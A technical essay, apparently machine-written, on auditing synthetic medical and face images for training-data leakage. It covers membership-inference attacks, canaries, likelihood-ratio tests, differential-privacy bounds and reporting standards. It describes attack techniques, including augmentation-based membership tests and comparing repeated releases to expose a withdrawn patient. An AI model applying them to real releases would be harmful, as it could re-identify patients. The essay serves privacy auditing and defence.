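Dai and Gifford (2024) described the method earlier in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*. They train an ensemble of diffusion models on different, overlapping parts of the data, because retraining a generator without each image in turn would take far too long. To remove an image, they switch off the models that trained on it and generate the picture again with the rest. MIT's *When AI art has no author* describes this as the first exact method for such deletion at scale. In one experiment with public-domain art by 744 artists, the researchers regenerated a picture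 as if each artist in turn had been left out. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reports that the finding applies to most images from generators trained on large datasets.

The comparison is close to the membership game. If removing a photo $x$ changed nothing in any possible release, no attack could beat guessing. Dai gives a less strict test in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), saying that an output that "doesn't change much" can't be attributed to the missing data.

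That difference matters because small changes add up over a release. Suppose the presence of $x$ shifts the evidence from one picture by a hundredth of a standard deviation, so that an attack using that picture alone has an AUC of 0.503. Over 10,000 independent pictures, the shift grows by a factor of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, to one standard deviation. The AUC becomes 0.76, and the attack identifies about 9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The release as a whole could therefore reveal who was in the training data even if every picture in it were unattributable in the everyday sense.

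Near-duplicates cause a second difficulty. Dai points out that a generator might still produce something like a famous painting after the painting is removed from the training data, because parodies and glimpses of it remain. Similarly, removing one of a patient's eight photos may change very little because the other seven are still there. An owner who wants to know whether the patient is exposed has to remove all eight.

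The effect also weakens as the training set shrinks, and the clinic has only hundreds of photos. The method could still be useful in an audit, because an owner who trains such an ensemble can compare many pictures made with and without a patient's photos, while an outside attacker can only estimate that comparison. The result would apply to the ensemble, not to a single generator fine-tuned on all the photos.

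### The settings compared

| Setting | Effect on leakage | Size of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher image-to-image strength | Lower | Faces, 0.6 to 1.0: TPR 25.2% to 8.9%. X-rays: none | Moderate for direction, weak for size: two runs that disagree, and duplicated AUCs |
| Higher LoRA rank | Higher | Rank 16 to 256: AUC up by 0.04 to 0.24; TPR up clearly only on X-rays | Moderate: same direction on three datasets |
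| Stronger guidance | No visible trend | Faces: TPR between 11.8% and 13.4% | Weak: textual inversion only |
| Larger training set | Lower | Matsumoto and colleagues: AUC 0.931 to 0.503 from 600 to 12,000 photos | Strong: several teams and attacks |
| More passes over the photos | Higher | Bonnaire and colleagues: copies after about 300 steps per photo | Moderate: networks trained from scratch |
| More sampling steps | Unclear | Not among the settings of Chung and colleagues | None from their tests |
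| More released images | Higher or equal | Small for a diffuse signal, large for rare copies | Strong in theory for direction; size depends on the generator |
| Lower ε in DP-LDM | Lower on X-rays, flat elsewhere | X-rays, ε = 500 to 10: TPR 10.7% to 3.5% | Strong guarantee only if ε is small and correctly calculated; measurements weak |
| Heavier penalty in SMP-LoRA | Lower | Skin lesions, λ = 0.01 to 1.0: TPR 21.8% to 5.7%. X-rays: still 75.0% | Moderate against itself, weak against plain LoRA |
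| Adaptive freezing | Lower | GSA's AUC: 0.858 to 0.622 from scratch, 0.682 to 0.653 after fine-tuning | Moderate for internal-access attacks; no image-only test |
| PAC noise after fine-tuning | Probably lower | Not measured | Weak: no attack, and a limit that doesn't protect each member |

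## What a low leakage score establishes and what it does not

Suppose the clinic lowers its LoRA rank, stops fine-tuning earlier and repeats its audit, scoring 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members against the images it plans to publish. The AUC is now 0.51, and at the threshold that flags 10 non-members, the attack flags 14 members instead of 73. The clinic wants to tell its patients that the images are private.

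The low score shows only that one attack, by someone who already knew some of the members, did little better than guessing on these 2,000 photos and this set of images. The TPR at 1% FPR is 1.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 2.3%, and the AUC's interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.54. Guessing would give 1% and 0.5, which both fall inside these intervals. The results are also consistent with a small leak, because the attack's true TPR could be as high as 2.3%, or 23 of every 1,000 members.

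People often claim more than this. Steier and colleagues, for example, write that if no more than half of the synthetic records lie closer to a training record than to a held-out one, the data gives an attacker no information about whether a particular person was in the training set. Yet this test can miss even 50 copies of one patient's photo, as the earlier example showed. Mitchell and colleagues more carefully call a low audit result a "necessary but often insufficient" condition for privacy.

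### A stronger or better-suited attack

Chung and colleagues chose simple attacks because they work on any generator, give results that are easy to interpret, and allow a direct comparison between methods with and without differential privacy. Many stronger attacks need a particular architecture or access to a model's internals. For example, an attack that measures denoising error can't run on a GAN or on condensed images, so they couldn't have used it to rank all nine methods in their comparison.

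That is a good argument for using a simple attack to compare generators, but it doesn't show that a low-scoring generator is safe. The comparison can also be uneven, since the same attack may work well on one dataset and miss most of the leakage in another, as the similarity attack apparently did on X-rays.

The problem is worse when a defence changes the quantity that the attack measures. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined five defences for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One of them, HAMP, replaces the classifier's confidence scores with random ones that keep only the order of the classes. A standard attack based on confidence identified 2.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The researchers then wrote an attack that ignores confidence. It runs the classifier on 18 shifted or mirrored copies of a photo and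 records which ones are labelled correctly, since a classifier tends to get more of them right if it trained on the photo. This attack identified almost three times as many members, which shows that HAMP had hidden evidence of membership from the first attack without removing it.

The same applies to image releases, where a filter can leave gaps that reveal members and an attacker can repeat a background edit. For each protective step, the owner should work out what trace it leaves and write at least one attack to detect that trace.

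No number of failed attacks proves that every attack would fail, but a failure is more informative if the owner has shown that the attack can succeed. The clinic could fine-tune another generator on the same photos for far too long, save copies at several points in training, and attack images from each copy. If the attack still finds nothing when the images have visibly begun to copy the photos, its low score on the real release is very weak evidence that the release doesn't leak.

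### Ten exposed patients among a thousand

Even a strong attack can produce a reassuring average. Suppose 10 of the clinic's 1,000 members are fully exposed, so that they score higher than every non-member, while the other 990 are indistinguishable from non-members. An exposed member always beats a random non-member, and a safe one does so half the time, so

$$\text{AUC} = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505.$$

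At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack catches all the exposed members and 1% of the others:

$$\text{TPR} = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = 1.99\%.$$

The AUC's difference from chance is well within the error of a test this size. At this TPR, the attack correctly identifies about 20 members and produces 10 false alarms, a result that guessing would match or beat about one time in twenty. Many reviewers would approve the release, although an attacker could identify 10 patients with near certainty.

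The clinic could have spotted the problem by checking the ten highest-scoring photos. All ten would be members, which would happen by luck in only about one in a thousand audits. This check works only if the exposed photos have the highest scores overall. A photo of a rare lesion might have a score that is ordinary for the collection but far higher than it would have had if the clinic had left it out of the training set.

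Adding safe patients makes the averages look better still. With 10,000 members and the same 10 exposed, the AUC falls to 0.5005 and the TPR to 1.1%, but nothing has improved for those 10. Aerni and colleagues take this to its limit with a "name and shame" defence, an imaginary program that outputs 1 if one particular photo is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. The program fully exposes that photo and protects all the others. For a test set of $|D|$ photos, they show that any attack on it satisfies

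$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|},$$

so a large enough test set makes the program look almost perfectly private.

An average leakage score can hide large differences between groups of photos, as it did in Zhao and Zhang's condensation experiments. One method started from 10,000 of roughly 50,000 private photos and adjusted them into a synthetic training set. The attack on the resulting classifier caught 18.0% of the mislabelled test photos overall, but 88.9% of those that had served as starting points and only 0.2% of the rest.

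### Testing the most vulnerable records

Aerni and colleagues therefore propose measuring the risk to the most vulnerable record. Most audits train one model and count how many different photos the attack gets right. Here the photo $x$ stays fixed while the training run varies, and each photo has its own threshold $\tau_x$:

$$\text{TPR}_x = \Pr[s(x) > \tau_x \mid x \text{ in training}], \qquad \text{FPR}_x = \Pr[s(x) > \tau_x \mid x \text{ left out}]$$

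The probabilities are over many random training sets and runs. This is much closer to what differential privacy limits, because its guarantee has to hold for every record, not just the average one.

One experiment used 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack identified about 4% of the training photos in the usual kind of test, but the rate for the most vulnerable photo was 99.9%. The most exposed photos included people labelled "truck", a bird sitting on a car, and a boat on land.

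Training 20,000 generators for an audit is impractical. An audit can train far fewer models if it uses canaries chosen to be about as exposed as the most vulnerable real record. One study took 500 canaries and trained 64 classifiers, putting each canary in the training data of a random half of the classifiers. That gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about canaries that were absent, so a 0.1% false-positive rate allows 16 false alarms.

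The 500 most vulnerable real photos don't work well as canaries. Their combined TPR was only 63%, because vulnerability falls off quickly down the list. Photos with random wrong labels came close to the 99.9%, because a classifier can't learn a random label from other examples and has to memorise it. The canaries should also have little effect on each other. If an auditor adds hundreds of pictures of boats on land, the classifier learns that boats can be on land, and each picture stops being unusual.

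The right canaries depend on the defence. Self-supervised training learns from pictures without their labels, so mislabelled canaries revealed no extra leakage, but unusual pictures from another collection raised the TPR to as much as 65%. Another defence, SELENA, trains several classifiers on overlapping parts of the data. It then trains a final classifier on their predictions, using for each photo only predictions from classifiers that didn't train on it. Mislabelled canaries gave a TPR of 13.8% against SELENA, rising to 52.7% when each one also had a duplicate in the pool of canaries, because the wrong label could leak through the prediction for the duplicate.

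Testing the five defences with canaries gave TPRs from 2 to more than 50 times as high as the average over ordinary photos. It also changed how the defences ranked. One that trains its final classifier only on synthetic images had looked like one of the most private, but its TPR with canaries was 72.2%, the second worst of the five.

These were all tests of classifiers. For a clinic that publishes images, a wrong disease name is a poor canary, since an attack based on visual similarity ignores labels. Invented photos of unusual lesions would be better, as long as they aren't too strange. In tests on text, Mitchell and colleagues found that random strings of tokens usually made weaker canaries than odd but plausible emails. One likely reason is that LoRA has limited capacity to learn something so unlike the rest of the data. In some of their tests with DP training, the plausible canaries leaked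 even when every other kind gave no significant result.

They recommend putting the canaries in the same training run as the model that will be released. The generator may then reproduce the canaries' invented lesions in the clinic's public images, where they could mislead researchers. Training a separate generator for the audit avoids that, but its score is only indirect evidence about the generator that made the public images. A hundred canaries would also be a large addition to a set of 900 photos.

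### The canary test in the synthetic-image benchmark

Chung and colleagues adapted this idea to classifiers trained on synthetic images, using the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA). In its standard form, the attacker trains shadow models with and without a photo $x$ and fits a normal curve to each group's scores. The attacker then checks which curve better explains the score $s$ that the released classifier gives:

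$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Suppose a photo's scores average 2 when it was in the training set and −1 when it wasn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A score of 1.5 is then about 20 times as likely if the photo was in the training set. Because each photo has its own two score distributions, an ordinary photo that scores high whether or not it was in the training set no longer causes a false alarm.

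The team used a set of training photos (for example, 100) as canaries. They trained some shadow models with the correct labels for these photos and others with wrong labels. The attack needs a lot of computation, so they ran it on only three methods: LoRA, textual inversion and data condensation. They report that LoRA and textual inversion had lower individual risk than a baseline classifier trained on the real photos with DP-SGD. Elsewhere in the paper, "DP-SGD" with an infinite $\varepsilon$ means ordinary training without privacy noise, so the meaning of this comparison depends heavily on which version they used as the baseline.

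They hypothesise that three synthetic images per photo dilute what the generator memorised, but they never varied that number to test this. The baseline also differs more fundamentally because it trains directly on the real photo and its wrong label.

Another explanation is that text-to-image generation may not preserve wrong labels, which also limited the test by Zhao and Zhang. In the skin-lesion experiment, a wrong label becomes a wrong disease name in one photo's caption. One bad caption among hundreds may hardly change the images the generator produces for that disease. The classifier would then never learn the wrong label, and the canary would look safe however many images the generator made.

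Another doubt is that the attack, as the paper describes it, compares training with the correct label to training with the wrong one. The photo is present both times, so the comparison tests whether the label left a trace, not whether the photo did. The test also covers only released classifiers, so it gives no evidence about the risk to individuals from released images.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by using visually unusual canaries, including each in a random half of the training sets, and making one, three and ten images per photo from the same generators. If dilution is the cause, the risk from the classifiers should fall as the number of images per photo rises.

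### Other harms

A generated image can show a recognisable face, home or trait even when a membership test does no better than guessing. Suppose a parent trains a portrait app on five snapshots of a child, all taken in the living room. A tester uses five other snapshots from the same afternoon as non-members. The generated portraits resemble both groups equally, so the test's AUC is 0.5, but they still show the child's face and the inside of the family's home.

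In this case the test is working correctly, but it only covers particular files, and the parent cares about the child. Testing by person instead of by file would help with the face, but finding out whether a stranger could recognise the room would take a separate recognisability test.

A weak attack can also miss outright copying. Zhao and Zhang found near-copies of private photos by looking at the synthetic images, although the attack's TPR was only 1.51%. They suggest that the classifier trained on these near-copies had memorised them but handled the originals much as it would handle new photos, so the attack on the originals failed.

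Some harms affect people who were never in the training set. If most of a clinic's synthetic melanomas appear on skin marked by a particular local occupation, readers may draw conclusions about everyone who does that work. No membership test would detect this, and differential privacy wouldn't prevent it, because the pattern would remain if any one patient were removed from the training set.

### Repeated and larger releases

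An audit covers the images that exist when it is done. Suppose the clinic adds a few patients every quarter, fine-tunes again and publishes a new batch. Each batch alone leaks a little, with the average scores of members and non-members 0.3 standard deviations apart. In the normal-curve model, that gives an AUC of 0.58 and a TPR of 2.1% at 1% FPR.

An attacker can average a photo's scores over the batches. If the errors are independent, nine batches increase the gap by a factor of $\sqrt{9} = 3$, to 0.9 standard deviations, which raises the AUC to 0.74 and the TPR to 7.7%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because an ordinary-looking photo gets a misleadingly high score in every batch. An attacker who corrects for that with reference photos would recover some of the lost gain.

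Changes between batches can reveal even more. Suppose a patient withdraws consent and the clinic retrains without her photos. An attacker who saved the old batch counts 60 images close to her photo there and 40 in a new batch of the same size. Her photo is equally ordinary in both comparisons, so its ordinariness doesn't explain the drop. The counting error on the difference is about $\sqrt{60+40} = 10$, so the drop of 20 is two standard deviations, and the retraining she asked for has given the attacker evidence that she was a patient. The evidence is weaker if the clinic also changed its settings or removed many other people at the same time.

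A DP guarantee still holds after any further processing of the output, as Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*. A generator trained once with $\varepsilon = 2$ can therefore produce a million images under the same limit, provided that the clinic doesn't use the private photos again in prompts or filters. More images may help an attacker get closer to the limit, but not past it. Each further training run on the same photos raises the combined $\varepsilon$. Five runs at $\varepsilon = 2$ each have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 10 by the simplest rule, and less with better accounting.

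Direct measurements of these effects are scarce. Mitchell and colleagues, for instance, generated 100,000 texts in every test and say their results give no evidence on how release size matters. Until better measurements exist, an owner should keep every old release and attack all of them together before publishing another.

### Measured leakage and guaranteed limits

A successful attack gives a lower bound on how much a release leaks, and a DP guarantee gives an upper bound. The clinic's new audit is consistent with no leakage, so its lower bound is zero. If the clinic had also trained with DP, the most that any attack could reveal would lie between zero and the DP bound, and that range can be very wide when $\varepsilon$ is large.

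How wide depends partly on the conversion from $\varepsilon$ to risk. Kulynych and colleagues work with a curve $f$, where $f(\alpha)$ is the lowest share of members that any attack could miss at a false-positive rate of $\alpha$. The highest possible TPR is then $1 - f(\alpha)$. If all an owner knows is $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the curve is

$$f(\alpha) = \max\{0,\ 1-\delta-e^{\varepsilon}\alpha,\ e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\alpha)\}.$$

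This assumes the worst mechanism with those two numbers. An owner who knows how the noise was added can often use a better curve. For a single addition of Gaussian noise, the highest TPR follows the normal-curve formula used for audits, with $\mu$ set by the amount of noise. The table compares the two curves at $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, from ε and δ alone | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, one addition of Gaussian noise |
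|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 11% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 37% |

With the full curve, even an $\varepsilon$ of 10 gives some guarantee at this false-positive rate, though a bound of 37% is still far from reassuring. DP-SGD adds noise thousands of times, so computing its curve requires privacy-accounting software.

The same curve also limits other attacks. In the setting that Kulynych and colleagues study, the attacker knows every training record except one and tries to single out that record, infer one of its attributes or reconstruct it. Let the baseline be the attacker's best chance of success without the release. Then

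$$\text{success} \le 1 - f(\text{baseline}).$$

If an attacker could guess a hidden detail of a photo 1% of the time without the release, the bottom row of the table also limits that attack's success rate to 37% with the release. A low membership score doesn't set such a limit on other attacks, because it describes only one membership attack, while the inequality depends on the best possible one.

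Their main example is the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, which has an $\varepsilon$ of 10.6. For the same data and noise, the upper limit on how much an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute can rise is more than 99 percentage points under a standard conversion, 73 under an earlier numerical method, and 52 under theirs. SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, a summary from a European health-data project that includes some of the same researchers, describes another setting in which the limit falls from 99% to 26%. It adds that an $\varepsilon$ of 5 to 10 is common in practice because stricter settings often make the data much less useful.

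The baseline can make these figures look better than they are. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues put the largest increase in the census example at under 0.001 percentage points. But they define the baseline as the best guess available without the release. Guessing that everyone is healthy is right 99.99% of the time, so even a release that named every patient could add only 0.01 percentage points. The small figure therefore should not reassure someone with the disease much. Kulynych and colleagues also warn about the opposite error, where an organisation picks an unrealistically low baseline to make the risk appear small.

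Training with a large $\varepsilon$ may still protect people well. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy until its $\varepsilon$ exceeded 100 million, which makes the formal guarantee meaningless. Other defences with similar accuracy had canary TPRs at least 5.5 times as high as DP-SGD's. But this evidence of protection is an attack score, which a new attack could overturn.

### What membership tests are still good for

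A high score from a fair test is still enough to stop a release, because one working attack proves there is a leak. The clinic's first audit found a TPR of 7.3%, which gave the clinic good reason to change its settings, and that finding holds regardless of how untried attacks would perform.

An owner can also use the tests to compare settings if the attack, the photos and the number of images stay the same. These comparisons are most reliable for small changes to one generator, such as a lower LoRA rank, and less reliable for very different methods, as the reordering of the five classifier defences showed. An owner choosing between a filter and DP training should run an attack suited to each and compare the highest scores.

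Membership inference attacks can also find faults in differentially private (DP) training software. Suppose a programmer clips the average gradient of a batch of 64 photos instead of clipping each photo's gradient before averaging. One unusual photo can then move the average at least 64 times as far as the noise was meant to hide. The software still reports $\varepsilon = 1$, and the generated images may look fine. An auditor adds 3,000 unusual test photos, called canaries, to the training set and holds back another 3,000. The attack flags 300 of the added canaries and 30 of those held back, giving a true-positive rate of 10% at a false-positive rate of 1%. If $\varepsilon$ were really 1, the true-positive rate could be only about 2.7%. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, so either the code or the privacy calculation is wrong.

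### What to report with a low score

For someone else to be able to use a low score, the report should state:

- **The release:** the number of images, how the owner generated and filtered them, and any earlier releases based on the same photos.
- **The attack:** the attacker's access and auxiliary data, every attack tried, the features and settings used, and how the attacks took account of the sanitisation.
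- **The photos:** how the owner chose members and non-members, whether the unit is a photo or a person, and the result of the model-free check.
- **The result:** the raw counts, the AUC and the TPR at a stated FPR, all with intervals, and the score of the same attack on a generator known to leak.
- **The most exposed people:** results for suitable canaries, and for the highest-scoring members.
- **Other harms:** what the owner did to look for copies and for recognisable people or places, or a statement that nobody checked.
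- **Any DP guarantee:** $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the unit it protects, and which steps from the private photos to the released images it covers.
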